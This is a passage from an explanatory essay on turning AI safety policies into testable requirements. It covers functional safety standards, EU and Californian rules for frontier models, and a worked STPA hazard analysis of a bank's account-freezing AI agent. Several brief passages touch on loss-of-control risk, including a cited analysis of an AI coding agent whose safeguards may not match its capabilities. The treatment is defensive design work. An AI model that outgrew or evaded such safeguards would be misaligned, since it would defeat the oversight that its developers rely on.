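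Industries with dangerous machinery have worked with more complete standards for decades. *Functional safety* is the part of safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly, such as a sensor and valve that shut down an overheating reactor. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the usual steps. Engineers identify hazards, assess their likelihood and consequences, develop mitigations, and write a safety requirements specification, which includes how to test each measure. Then they design the system, check it, monitor it in use and document the result. Some standards apply across industries, such as IEC 61508 for electrical, electronic and programmable systems, and others adapt the approach to a single industry.

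IEC 61508 assigns a protection system one of four safety integrity levels (SILs) according to how much risk it has to remove. Each level has a numerical target for dangerous failures, given as a probability each time the system is needed for systems needed no more than once a year, and as a rate per hour for those that work often or continuously.

| Level | Dangerous failure when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
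|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Suppose pressure in a reactor would rise dangerously about once in ten years, and the company will tolerate a rupture once in 20,000 years. The shutdown system may then fail only once in every 2,000 times it is needed, which puts it in SIL 3. The standard does not supply the 20,000-year figure, so it also leaves the acceptable risk to the company or its regulator. Once they have chosen a figure, any engineer can calculate the same target for the shutdown system by division.

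The level also determines how engineers must work. Higher levels call for more redundancy and diversity in the design and more thorough software testing (McDermid and Jia, 2020, *Safety of Artificial Intelligence*). These rules are needed because the failure calculations deal with random hardware faults, such as a valve that sticks, while a mistake in a program is there from the start and takes effect whenever the right conditions occur. IEC 61508 therefore prescribes methods for keeping mistakes out of software instead of having engineers calculate a failure rate from its parts.

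ISO 26262 adapts this approach to cars. Engineers rate each hazardous event by how severe the injuries could be, how often drivers are in the situation, and how easily the driver or others could avoid harm. Together, the ratings give a level from A to D, or no special level for minor risks. Losing the brakes at motorway speed gets the worst rating on all three scales, which puts it in level D. If any one rating were a step lower, it would be in level C. The engineers then write a safety goal for the event and derive requirements for the vehicle's functions, then its technical design, and finally its hardware and software, recording the links between them. At level D, random hardware faults should violate the safety goal less than once in 100 million hours.

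ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, but a camera system that misses a white truck against a bright sky may have no broken part. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards like this, which arise from the limits of a function that works as designed, or from foreseeable misuse. Engineers look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, such as low sun or an unusual trailer. They redesign the function or restrict its use to address known dangerous scenarios, and use analysis and road testing to find unknown ones. The standard requires the manufacturer to set acceptance criteria and targets for this testing, but again leaves the manufacturer to justify the values.

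ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends both standards to AI components in road vehicles. It has engineers derive safety requirements for the AI component from those for the vehicle, set requirements for the training data, and build an argument that the component meets its safety requirements. It does not give a single error rate that would be safe for every component. It is a publicly available specification, which needs less agreement than a full ISO standard. In 2020, McDermid and Jia complained that emerging standards set requirements "around" the AI without making clear what evidence would show that a system met them. ISO/PAS 8800 partly addresses this for road vehicles. A more general specification on functional safety and AI, ISO/IEC TS 22440, was still in development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité.

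### Why a failure target is hard to transfer to a learned model

A failure target is useful only if engineers can define a dangerous failure, count the occasions when one could happen, and expect future occasions to resemble those they tested. The reactor's shutdown system meets these conditions quite well, but a learned model in open-ended use may meet none of them.

Defining a failure is difficult because nobody writes a full specification for a learned component. The National Academies point out that training examples take the place of a specification and cannot cover every possible input. Engineers can't define in terms of pixels what it means for an image to contain a car. A general assistant's answer may help one user, while another user may use the same answer to harm a third party. Defining a failure of the hiring program is also difficult because an employer almost never finds out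 how well a rejected applicant would have done the job.

Even with an agreed definition, the failure rate depends on which inputs arrive. Training tends to sacrifice accuracy on rare cases for accuracy on common ones. A model that errs on 0.1% of common cases and 10% of rare ones errs about 0.2% of the time overall if rare cases make up 1% of its work. If the same model is used where rare cases make up 20%, it errs about 2.1% of the time, roughly ten times as often. The National Academies describe this happening to medical imaging systems trained at a university hospital and then used in one with a very different mix of patients. The problem is worse for a general-purpose model because some users search for inputs that make it fail, and a failure rate measured on ordinary questions will not predict how often they succeed.

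Hardware engineers often meet a demanding target by duplicating a part. If two valves each fail once in 100 uses, for unrelated reasons, both will fail together once in 10,000. But if a tenth of each valve's failures have a cause that disables both, the pair fails about once in 900 uses, and most of the benefit of the second valve is lost. Ariane 5's backup unit had the same design error as the active one, and two models trained on similar data may likewise share far more than a tenth of their mistakes.

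The target failure rates are also very low. The highest rate that SIL 3 allows is one dangerous failure in ten million hours, or more than 1,100 years of continuous running, and testers cannot practically observe a single system for that long. The National Academies conclude in their report that today's machine learning components do not yet meet the standards for safety-critical work, because the statistical assumptions behind them give too little weight to rare events. They propose dividing the conditions of use into scenarios and setting stricter accuracy targets where an error would do more harm. This approach is promising for a warehouse robot, whose designers can list most of the situations it will face, but much less so for an assistant that anyone can ask about anything.

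Engineers can still write precise requirements without a failure rate. McDermid and Jia note that people often set goals for AI such as performing better than a human, which are hard to turn into requirements on a component. They start instead from a specific hazard, using the example of a system that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sudden changes in the dose of drugs that raise blood pressure can cause dangerously high or low pressure or disturb the heart's rhythm. The original model recommended a sudden major change for 35% of patients, whereas clinicians made one for 2.6%. Engineers can turn this hazard into a limit by checking whether the dose changes by more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute between successive recommendations. The limit covers only this hazard, so a model that meets it could still recommend a poor treatment.

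### Rules for general-purpose models

The developers of the most capable general-purpose models have no harmonised standard to follow, and the Commission had not requested one by October 2026. It points them to the EU's voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025. The code's safety chapter covers models that pose *systemic risk*, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Signatories must write a safety framework, evaluate their models, report serious incidents, and assess risks that include help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of human control. They must also define measurable levels of risk and explain when they would consider a risk acceptable, but each company chooses its own levels and acceptance criteria.

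The code is more specific about people. Its Commitment 8 requires a provider to allocate responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The provider must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy attitude to risk. In systems safety terms, this identifies some of the controllers above the model. Even so, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis with a detailed checklist published by the Commission's digital department, DG CNECT, treats the allocation of responsibilities as the part most in need of clarification. Providers can rely on the code to show that they meet their duties, but it has limited legal effect and gives no presumption of conformity, according to the recitals in the Official Journal of the European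 Union.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, makes a company's own safety document legally binding. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and puts the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework describing how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, choose safeguards, use outside assessors and govern the work internally. The law defines catastrophic risk partly by numbers, as a contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident of certain kinds. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. A large developer that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 therefore defines the loss quite precisely, but leaves developers to decide almost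 all of the steps from that loss to engineering requirements. Because specific promises are easier to break than vague ones, the law also gives a cautious company a reason to promise little.

SB 53 requires companies to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks. One American candidate is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023 for voluntary use with any AI system. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under the framework, an organisation defines, assesses and documents its processes for human oversight in line with its own policies, so engineers must look to the company's management for the details. The framework also does not prescribe how much risk to tolerate.

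The newest American commitments, which are voluntary, are at an earlier stage. Leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump in September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Until the standards exist, an auditor can check that a company has a safety team but has no common list of controls the team must operate.

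### For and against vague rules

Legislators have good reasons to leave details out. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before general-purpose chatbots were in wide use, and the Council and Parliament added a chapter on general-purpose models during negotiations. An accuracy figure set in 2021 would have become outdated. This can happen to standards too. In the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, a single line in the software tables, written before modern machine learning, recommends against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. A broad duty can also cover both a hiring program and a surgical robot, while a single error rate would not make sense for both. The provider also usually knows far more about its system than a legislator does.

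The same freedom lets a company decide what counts as compliance. The provider of the hiring program can choose the acceptable risk, the metric and the threshold, and then carry out the assessment itself. Competition may push the provider towards requirements that its product already meets. Moving these decisions into standards helps only partly, because the bodies that write standards are private. A non-governmental organisation complained that the European Commission had not done enough to make the writing of standards transparent, inclusive and accountable. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked for more transparency (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)), although it closed the complaint without finding maladministration.

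A vague goal does less harm when a rule also prescribes how companies must turn it into requirements. ISO 26262 lets a carmaker rate its own hazards, but a reviewer can see each rating, dispute it, and trace how correcting it would change the brakes. Article 9 and its draft standard require a documented process but give companies much more freedom in how they derive each requirement. A regulator who thinks a threshold is too lenient would have to start by asking which loss the company was trying to prevent and how it derived the threshold from that loss.

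## Turning a policy into losses, hazards and system constraints

Engineers who use STPA write down the losses before they set any threshold. They do this in the first of the method's four steps, where they also decide where the system ends and list the constraints. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) advises starting STPA before anyone has made the main design decisions, so that the results can shape them.

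### Naming the losses

In a constructed example, a bank runs an AI agent that watches payments and freezes any account it suspects of fraud. A freeze stops every card, transfer, standing order and cash withdrawal. The agent acts immediately, and fraud analysts review its freezes afterwards. The bank's policy requires effective human oversight of automated decisions with serious effects.

The bank's engineers begin with the stakeholders. Customers want to be able to spend their money and don't want anyone else to spend it. Landlords and employees depend on payments from those customers. Fraud analysts don't want the blame for freezes they had no time to check, and managers worry about costs and fines. The engineers then turn what these people value into losses:

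- L-1: A customer suffers serious hardship because they cannot use their own money.
- L-2: A customer loses money to fraud.
- L-3: A customer has to live with a serious decision that they had no fair chance to challenge.

The policy requires oversight without naming any of these losses, so the engineers have to decide what the oversight is for. If they list only L-1 and L-2, oversight is just a way to reduce mistakes, and the bank could argue for removing the analysts once the agent makes fewer mistakes than they do. If they also list L-3, customers would still be entitled to a hearing.

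The team should describe a loss without mentioning a component or a cause, such as a software error, because it does not yet know the causes. Leveson and Thomas also tell teams to record any losses they have deliberately left out. For example, if the bank's engineers exclude damage to its reputation, a reviewer should be able to see that they did.

### Drawing the boundary

The most useful boundary covers everything the designers have some control over. For the bank, this includes the agent, the analysts, the call centre, the rules that managers set and the software that blocks payments. Criminals, other banks and the customer's savings held elsewhere are outside it.

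The designers must be able to do something about a hazard, but a loss may also depend on things outside the system boundary, like the wind at the chemical plant. The bank cannot know whether a customer with a frozen account has cash at home, so it has to assume the worst case, a customer with no other money whose rent is due that night.

Engineers who drew the boundary around the fraud model alone could not deal with a customer who waits three days for someone to answer the phone. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, reached a similar view when they tried STPA on three AI systems. They drew boundaries around the processes of developing and using a model, because developers control the data and the design but have little control over what the model learns. For a program that generates images, they found "use of the demo" too vague a boundary to show whether anyone could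 control a given hazard, and instead looked at how a user makes and publishes one image.

### From hazards to constraints

Leveson and Thomas count a state that could lead to a loss as a hazard only if the designers want to prevent it. An aircraft in flight can crash, but being in flight is not a hazard, because aircraft are meant to fly.

This criterion affects how the bank's engineers write a hazard about oversight. They might start with "an account is frozen and nobody has reviewed the freeze". But the agent acts first and analysts review later, so every freeze begins in that state. The engineers can either make the agent wait for approval, which gives a thief time to empty the account, or add a review deadline. They choose a deadline but don't set its length yet. Leveson and Thomas also leave a value open in an aircraft example, where the required braking rate is "TBD" (to be determined).

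Inverting a hazard gives a first-level constraint. If the hazard is that aircraft fly too close together, the constraint is that they must keep a minimum distance apart. Engineers should also assume that the hazard will sometimes occur anyway, and write a second-level constraint in the form "if the hazard occurs, the system must detect it and do X". If aircraft do come too close, something must detect this and prevent a collision. The constraint does not name a particular collision-avoidance device, because doing so this early could rule out a better solution.

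The bank's engineers arrive at four hazards. The losses each could lead to are in square brackets.

| Hazard | First-level constraint | Second-level constraint |
|---|---|---|
| H-1: An account stays frozen although the bank's evidence gives no good reason to suspect fraud [L-1, L-3] | SC-1a: The bank must keep an account open unless its evidence gives good reason to suspect fraud | SC-1b: If H-1 occurs, the bank must detect the mistake, lift the freeze and compensate the customer |
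| H-2: An account can still send money although the bank's evidence points clearly to fraud [L-2] | SC-2a: The bank must stop payments from an account when its evidence points clearly to fraud | SC-2b: If H-2 occurs, the bank must detect it, stop further payments and try to recover the money |
| H-3: A customer with a frozen account cannot get any money from the bank for essentials [L-1] | SC-3a: Every customer with a frozen account must be able to get money for essentials | SC-3b: If H-3 occurs, the bank must detect it and get money to the customer before they miss an essential payment |
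| H-4: A freeze continues past the review deadline without a decision by a person who has the evidence, the customer's explanation and the power to lift it [L-1, L-3] | SC-4a: No freeze may continue past the deadline unless such a person has decided that it should | SC-4b: If H-4 occurs, the bank must detect the overdue review and limit the harm to the customer until someone decides |

H-3 applies even when the agent is right. If a thief has taken over an account, the bank should freeze it, but the real owner still has to buy food. A team that thought only about the model's accuracy would probably miss this.

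The second-level constraints also expose decisions that the policy leaves open. The simplest way to meet SC-4b would be to lift any freeze that nobody has reviewed in time, but then a thief could get the money by waiting for a busy weekend. Keeping the freeze would lock the customer out of the account because the bank lacks staff. The engineers might choose a compromise, such as reopening the account for small purchases, and a manager would have to approve that choice.

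Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, wrote constraints of the same form for an AI coding agent inside a company that develops such models. One hazard is that the safeguards do not match what the model can do. The first-level constraint is that the safeguards must always match or exceed the model's capabilities. The second-level constraint is that the system must detect any mismatch, then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to what the existing safeguards can cover.

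### Common errors

The most common error is to write a cause instead of a hazard. "The fraud model wrongly flags a payment" is only one possible cause of H-1. An analyst might also freeze the wrong account because two customers share a name, or forget to lift a freeze after clearing the customer. Engineers who start from the model's error will look for what led to it and may never find these other causes of H-1. "The server that holds the review queue fails" is also a cause rather than a hazard. It describes a broken component, and reviews can be late even when every server is working.

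Some entries describe things the bank has little or no influence over. "Criminals steal a customer's password" describes the environment, so it cannot be a hazard of the bank's system. "Fraud increases across the country" might be a real loss to society, but if the bank has little effect on it, the engineers will find no hazard to connect it to. They can narrow the loss to fraud against the bank's customers, or record that they have excluded it.

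Engineers also write hazards such as "the agent makes an unsafe freeze". This is circular, because the list of hazards is supposed to define what "unsafe" means.

Finally, a list of hazards can be too long to use. Leveson and Thomas suggest grouping hazards if there are more than about seven to ten, because reviewers struggle to see what is missing from a long list. A bank that wrote separate hazards for each type of card, payment and customer could reach sixty and still overlook H-3. Sub-hazards can add detail later. Leveson and Thomas split "aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground" into ten sub-hazards covering braking, acceleration and steering, each of which gives a more specific constraint. The bank could split H-3 into cash, card purchases and rent.

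### When constraints conflict

SC-1a protects customers' access to their money, and SC-2a protects them from theft. The bank may either freeze or leave open the many accounts where the evidence falls between "good reason to suspect" and "points clearly to fraud". Suppose thieves take over 100 accounts in a month. On a cautious setting, the agent freezes 90 of them and 900 other accounts. On a more relaxed setting, it freezes 60 of them and 100 others. The cautious setting protects 30 more customers from theft but locks 800 more out of accounts that thieves hadn't taken over. STPA contains no formula for choosing between the settings, so someone has to decide how cautious the agent should be.

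Teams can rank their losses, but a strict ranking doesn't help much. A bank that always put preventing fraud ahead of access would freeze every account. Teams could instead combine several rankings, but the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule can merge rankings of three or more options into one overall ranking while meeting a few conditions that most people would consider reasonable. Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft University of Technology, has applied this result to engineers who rank designs by several values. Teams could avoid the problem by measuring how much better one design is than another on a common scale, but few people would agree on how many days without money are as bad as a stolen €500.

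A better design sometimes eases the conflict. Amsterdam Economic Board's *Value hierarchy* recounts van de Poel's example of the Oosterschelde, a sea inlet in the Netherlands that engineers had planned to dam to prevent flooding. Fishermen and environmental groups objected that this would destroy the saltwater ecosystem, so the engineers instead built a barrier that closes only in severe weather. The bank could similarly hold the one suspicious transfer and let small card purchases through. A mistaken freeze would then do much less harm, so the bank could be more cautious about large transfers. But a thief with the card could still spend small amounts, so some of the conflict remains.

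### Who chooses the losses

Leveson and Thomas say that managers, government regulations or customers may define the losses, and that a loss can be anything unacceptable to any stakeholder, which gives a team a lot of freedom. An aviation example published by INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, lists deaths, serious injuries and reduced profit from damage to an airline's reputation. *Designing for Values*, a university textbook, counts anyone affected by a technology as a stakeholder, but an engineer with a deadline is likely to consult only nearby colleagues.

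This may not matter much in aviation, where everyone agrees that a plane should not crash. Rismani and colleagues point out that people disagree about which harms from AI count and how much of each is acceptable. They found that the first step of STPA needed substantial reinterpretation for AI. *RL-STPA* (2026) adapts the method to systems that learn by trial and reward, but leaves that step unchanged. These findings are compatible because the procedure can stay the same even when it is much harder to agree on which losses to list.

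One criticism of STPA is that it takes values as given. A team can follow every instruction correctly while working from a list of losses that leaves out the people most at risk. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, more than 26,000 families faced false accusations of fraud, and many went into debt or had to sell their homes. Dobbe argues that if officials had modelled what a false accusation does to a family's finances and health, they could have written constraints to rule out unjustified accusations. But a team whose only listed loss was money paid to fraudsters would have had no reason to write such a constraint. Dobbe also warns that system safety methods always change and impose power relationships, and wants vulnerable people to have a say in the process.

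Rismani and colleagues reply that nobody can force an analyst to be thorough, but that listing the losses first makes an omission visible and open to challenge. Leaving the losses unlisted is often worse. Bos de Vos (2020), in *A framework for designing for divergent values*, observes that people on a project may believe they share the same goals while pursuing different ones, until a change in the requirements or the departure of one party reveals the conflict. Carlucci and colleagues similarly claim only that STPA makes analysts' judgements auditable, not that it removes them. For example, readers can see and dispute their choice to define losses from the AI developer's point of view and to treat deaths as losses to society, a stakeholder outside the boundary. Carlucci and colleagues made this choice because mixing the two levels would have made the analysis too diffuse to give usable requirements.

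This reply works only if the people left out can see the list. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines a program that helps caseworkers in a Dutch city decide who is eligible for welfare. The city's public register of algorithms recorded that officials had assessed the program's effect on fundamental rights, but not what they had found. A bank could likewise announce that it had completed an STPA without publishing the losses it had identified.

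De Troya and colleagues also tried to bring in outsiders, since analysts usually consult only designers, managers and other insiders. They worked with four municipal staff, two people from the ombudsman's office, which mediates between residents and the city, and two from civil society organisations. They reasoned that people know when a system has harmed them but often need expert help to make their case. One loss in the resulting analysis, being unable to contest a decision, is much like L-3. But no welfare applicants took part, and participants mainly helped map the system before the researchers did the full analysis themselves. The ombudsman staff had doubts about the map. One noted that the only human connection in it was the meeting between citizen and caseworker, and another called the systems view "a completely different way of thinking" from their own work.

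Listing losses openly is better than leaving them implicit, but it does not give a say to people who are absent when the list is written. To give them one, a bank or its regulator would need a separate rule about whom the engineers must consult. Those consulted should include customers whose accounts the bank has frozen by mistake.

### Two other routes from values to requirements

Delft Design for Values (2018) describes Van de Poel's three-level *value hierarchy*, in which designers translate a value into norms and the norms into design requirements. In his example of housing for chickens, they might start from animal welfare, derive the norm that hens should have enough space, and then require a minimum floor area per hen. Designers have to check that each norm is an appropriate response to the value. Someone who objects to the floor area can also work back up the hierarchy, asking which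 norm it serves and whether a different figure would serve that norm better.

For the bank, the value could be access to one's own money, and the norm could be that customers under suspicion can still pay for essentials. A requirement might be that a frozen account allows €50 a day of purchases in food shops and pharmacies. The norm is almost the same as SC-3a, so the two methods agree here. But the hierarchy has no separate step for deciding what to do once someone has broken the norm, which SC-3b covers, and it does not assign the work to anyone. Its advantage is that it can start from any value, including one that is hard to express as a bad outcome.

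The second route is IEEE 7000-2021, a voluntary standard from the engineering association IEEE (2021) for addressing ethical concerns during system design. Spiekermann, who was vice-chair of the group that wrote the standard, and Winkler explain how it works in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (2022). The project team and a broad group of stakeholder representatives imagine the system in use on a large scale. Drawing on three schools of moral philosophy, they ask which human, social or economic values it would help or harm (utilitarianism), how it would affect people's character in the long run (virtue ethics), and which of their own principles or priorities that they want society to preserve would be affected (duty ethics). *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* (2022) found that different theories encourage people to see the same technology differently, which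 is a reason to use several.

In three case studies, stakeholders answering the questions named 16 to 19 values each on average, and students examining a telemedicine company in Vienna found 54 ways its platform could violate values and 63 positive values it could promote. The team groups these into clusters around core values such as privacy, and draws on law and philosophy to fill gaps. Executives and stakeholder representatives then rank the clusters. Their criteria include whether the system is good for society, whether it treats people merely as a means, and whether the organisation's leaders can accept responsibility for the ranking.

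Next, the team writes *ethical value requirements*, which may apply to the technology or the organisation, and enters them in a register. In Spiekermann and Winkler's example, a user must be able to consent to data processing in an easy and informed way. "Informed" means that the information is instantly accessible and a layperson can understand it. A tester would still need a way to measure understanding, and Spiekermann and Winkler recommend adding thresholds where possible. ISO (2022), which adopted the standard, states that the standard gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms to apply values such as fairness and privacy.

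IEEE 7000 is stronger than STPA on whom to ask, while STPA is stronger on what could go wrong and who has to prevent it. The bank's engineers could therefore use the three questions to find losses and then continue with STPA. Rismani and colleagues did something similar when they drew on value-sensitive design, an older approach related to IEEE 7000, to widen their list of losses. Supporters of IEEE 7000 also have some evidence that the way of asking matters. In a classroom exercise in Vienna, students studied a system for tracking customers' location in a fashion shop. Those who had read a standard list of values chose privacy as the main ethical issue. Those who had not read the list, but had visited the shop and talked to its elderly customers, found that helpfulness was the most important value. The exercise was small, and the groups differed in two ways, so it can't show whether the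 list or the visit made the difference.

### Policies that fit badly

Hazards are easier to define for a policy against injury, theft or unreviewed decisions than for one against unfairness, because the first three each involve a state that engineers can describe and prevent. *E-LENS* (2025), which uses STPA for AI ethics, gives loss of fairness as an example of a loss. But one frozen account rarely shows whether the bank is unfair, so the hazard has to describe a pattern, such as the bank mistakenly freezing accounts in one neighbourhood twice as often as in another. Engineers can test for this only after someone has decided which groups and error rates to compare.

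Policies that call for something good, such as a promise that AI will promote inclusion, fit this method less well. The bank could satisfy every constraint in the table and still do nothing for people without a bank account. Spiekermann and Winkler similarly argue that lists of principles based on avoiding harm are not enough to make a system ethical.

Respect for autonomy is the most difficult to translate into losses and hazards. Suppose a customer wants to put her savings into a scheme that the bank suspects is a scam, and the agent freezes her account. The freeze may save her money, but it also overrides her decision. If this wrongs her, it does so immediately, whether or not the scheme is genuine. A hazard is supposed to lead to a loss only under bad outside conditions, but here the hazard and the loss are the same event. Rismani and colleagues group autonomy with comfort under "quality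 of life" in their analysis of an automatic insulin pump. This includes autonomy in the analysis, but it could let one patient's added comfort offset the harm of ignoring another's wishes.

The bank's engineers could write a substitute requirement that the bank must not block a payment once the customer has read an explanation of the risk and confirmed the payment. A tester can check that the warning appeared and that the customer pressed the button. But scammers often coach their victims through such warnings, so the confirmation is weak evidence that the customer made a free and informed choice. Van de Poel's hierarchy lets the engineers directly state the norm that the bank respects its customers' informed decisions, but they would still need to work out how to tell whether a decision is informed.

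## From a model of control to requirements that can be tested

The bank's engineers now have four hazards and eight constraints, but every constraint is assigned to "the bank", so nobody in particular is responsible for meeting it yet. In the remaining three steps of STPA, engineers work out who could break each constraint, with which command and why. They then write requirements to prevent it.

### Who controls what

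Engineers start the second step by drawing a *control structure*, a diagram of the controllers and what passes between them. Controllers with more authority go higher up. Arrows pointing down are control actions, and arrows pointing up are feedback. The bank's structure, from the top down, looks like this:

| Controller | What it controls | Control actions | Feedback it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial regulator | The bank's management | Sets rules, orders changes, fines the bank | Complaints, inspection results, number of overdue reviews |
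| Management | The fraud department and the agent | Sets the number of analysts, the review deadline and how readily the agent freezes accounts | Freezes per day, cases waiting, money lost to fraud |
| Fraud analyst | Frozen accounts | Releases an account or confirms the freeze | The agent's reasons, payment history, the customer's explanation, time since the freeze |
| Agent | Customer accounts | Freezes an account | Payments, logins, analysts' past decisions |
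| Payment software | Individual payments | Blocks or allows a payment | Payment requests, the account's status |

An arrow means only that a command or report can pass between two controllers. Leveson and Thomas warn engineers not to assume that anyone obeys the command or that the report is accurate. They also distinguish control from influence. A pilot who declares an emergency makes air traffic control respond, but has no authority over it. Similarly, a customer who phones about a frozen card may prompt a review, but the call is feedback rather than a command.

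Engineers can derive the feedback column from each controller's responsibilities. In the handbook's aircraft example, a computer has to pulse the brakes during a skid, so it needs the wheel speeds to detect one. The bank's analyst has to end mistaken freezes before the deadline, so she has to know why the agent froze the account, what the customer says about it and how much time is left.

Drawing the structure can expose a flaw straight away. Suppose that in the bank's first design, customers give their explanation to call centre staff, who cannot release an account, and the explanation never reaches the analysts who can.

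Designers also tend to leave people out of the analysis when they assume those people will behave as planned. *Requirement Generation for Highly Integrated Aircraft Systems through STPA* (Scarinci, Quilici and colleagues, 2019) describes a pilot project at the aircraft maker Embraer on the system that supplies an airliner's cabin with air. The project team included cabin crew, maintenance staff and passengers in the analysis for this reason.

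### When a command is unsafe

In the third step, engineers ask when each control action would lead to a hazard. They consider four types of case: the controller doesn't give the action; gives it; gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order; or stops it too soon or continues it too long. For instance, an aircraft's automatic brakes may come on promptly at landing but release before the aircraft has slowed down. Leveson and Thomas say that these four types are provably complete. The second type includes giving too much or too little of the action, or giving it in the wrong direction, such as braking harder on one side.

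The bank's engineers fill in a table for the two commands that matter most to a customer under suspicion.

| | Freeze account (agent) | Release account (analyst) |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | UCA-1: The agent does not freeze an account when the evidence points clearly to fraud [H-2] | UCA-5: The analyst does not release an account when the evidence gives no good reason to suspect fraud [H-1] |
| Given | UCA-2: The agent freezes an account when the evidence gives no good reason to suspect fraud [H-1]<br>UCA-3: The agent freezes an account when the customer has no other way to get money from the bank [H-3] | UCA-6: The analyst releases an account when the evidence points clearly to fraud [H-2] |
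| Early, late or out of order | UCA-4: The agent freezes an account too late, after the evidence has pointed clearly to fraud for more than 10 seconds [H-2] | UCA-7: The analyst releases a wrongly frozen account after the review deadline [H-1, H-4]<br>UCA-8: The analyst releases a hijacked account before the customer has replaced the stolen password [H-2] |
| Too long or too short | Not applicable | Not applicable |

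The last row is empty because freezing and releasing are separate, instantaneous commands. A freeze that lasts too long appears in the table as a late release. If the bank gave each freeze an expiry time, the engineers would have to fill in the last row for the freeze.

Each entry names the controller, the type of error, the command, the context and the hazard. The context is needed because a command that was unsafe in every context would have no place in the design. The context has to describe the actual situation, not what the controller believes. "The agent freezes an account because it mistakes a holiday for a theft" wrongly includes the cause of the error, a mistake also found in badly written hazards. The engineers keep an entry even when a safeguard already exists. For example, the analyst's review is a safeguard against UCA-2, but they keep UCA-2 because they can't yet assume that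 the review works.

Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, gives a more systematic way to find the contexts. Engineers list the variables that appear in the hazards and go through every combination of their values. For the command to freeze an account, two variables are enough to show how this works:

| Evidence of fraud | Can the customer get money from the bank another way? | Hazardous to freeze? | Hazardous not to freeze? |
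|---|---|---|---|
| No good reason to suspect | Yes | Yes [H-1] | No |
| No good reason to suspect | No | Yes [H-1, H-3] | No |
| In between | Yes | No | No |
| In between | No | Yes [H-3] | No |
| Points clearly to fraud | Yes | No | Yes [H-2] |
| Points clearly to fraud | No | Yes [H-3] | Yes [H-2] |

Thomas turns this into logic that a computer can check. For a given controller and command, let HP(C) mean that giving the command in context C leads to some hazard, HNP(C) that withholding it does, and R(C) that the requirements tell the controller to give it. Safe requirements must satisfy

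HP(C) ⇒ ¬R(C)  and  HNP(C) ⇒ R(C)

If HP(C) and HNP(C) are both true, no R can satisfy both conditions. This happens in the last row of the table, where freezing the account leaves the customer without money and not freezing it lets the thief take it. Making the agent more accurate would not help. Thomas gives the example of a controller for train doors when a fire breaks out on a moving train. Opening the doors and keeping them shut are both hazardous, so he suggests letting passengers escape into the next carriage. The bank could similarly remove the conflict by giving the customer cash at a branch or through a courier once she has proved her identity, so that freezing the account no longer leaves her without money.

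The method takes more work as variables are added, because each one multiplies the number of contexts. Ten variables with three values each give 59,049 combinations. A program can list them, and engineers can merge rows in which a variable makes no difference, but people still have to judge which contexts are hazardous.

Engineers then invert each unsafe control action into a constraint on one controller. UCA-7 becomes "the analyst must release a wrongly frozen account by the review deadline". According to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), timing problems like this one may be especially hard to solve in AI systems because people and AI can work at such different speeds. The bank's agent can freeze an account in under a second, while an analyst needs several minutes to check whether the freeze was justified.

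### Why a release comes too late

Telling the analyst to be on time achieves nothing unless the engineers know why she might be late. In the fourth step they look for *loss scenarios*, which are causal accounts of how an unsafe control action or a hazard could come about. Suppose a student pays the deposit on a flat abroad, the agent freezes her account, and the bank has set a review deadline of 24 hours. Her release could come too late for several reasons:

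- The analyst has a wrong process model. She sees the agent's fraud score of 97%, takes the freeze to be correct, and sets the case aside until the student complains again.
- Feedback arrives late. The student explains the payment to the call centre at once, but staff type her explanation into a separate system that reaches the analysts the next day.
- The decision rule is faulty. The bank's procedure tells analysts to review the largest sums first, so a student with €900 keeps dropping behind richer customers.
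- Nobody carries out the command. The analyst releases the account on time, but the payment software processes releases overnight. She gets no confirmation either way and closes the case.

Leveson and Thomas say that the most common mistake in this step is to list single factors, such as "sensor failure", instead of describing the whole scenario. In one of their aircraft scenarios, the brakes don't come on after landing because the braking computer has wrongly registered that the aircraft has stopped. The engineers must also explain how this could happen while the aircraft is still moving. For example, the anti-skid function can briefly bring the measured wheel speed to zero. An engineer looking only for broken sensors would miss this cause, because no sensor has failed.

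In each of the four scenarios for the student, one case is delayed at a time. In another scenario, thousands of cases are late because no analyst ever opens them, and to explain this the engineers have to look one level up, at the bank's management.

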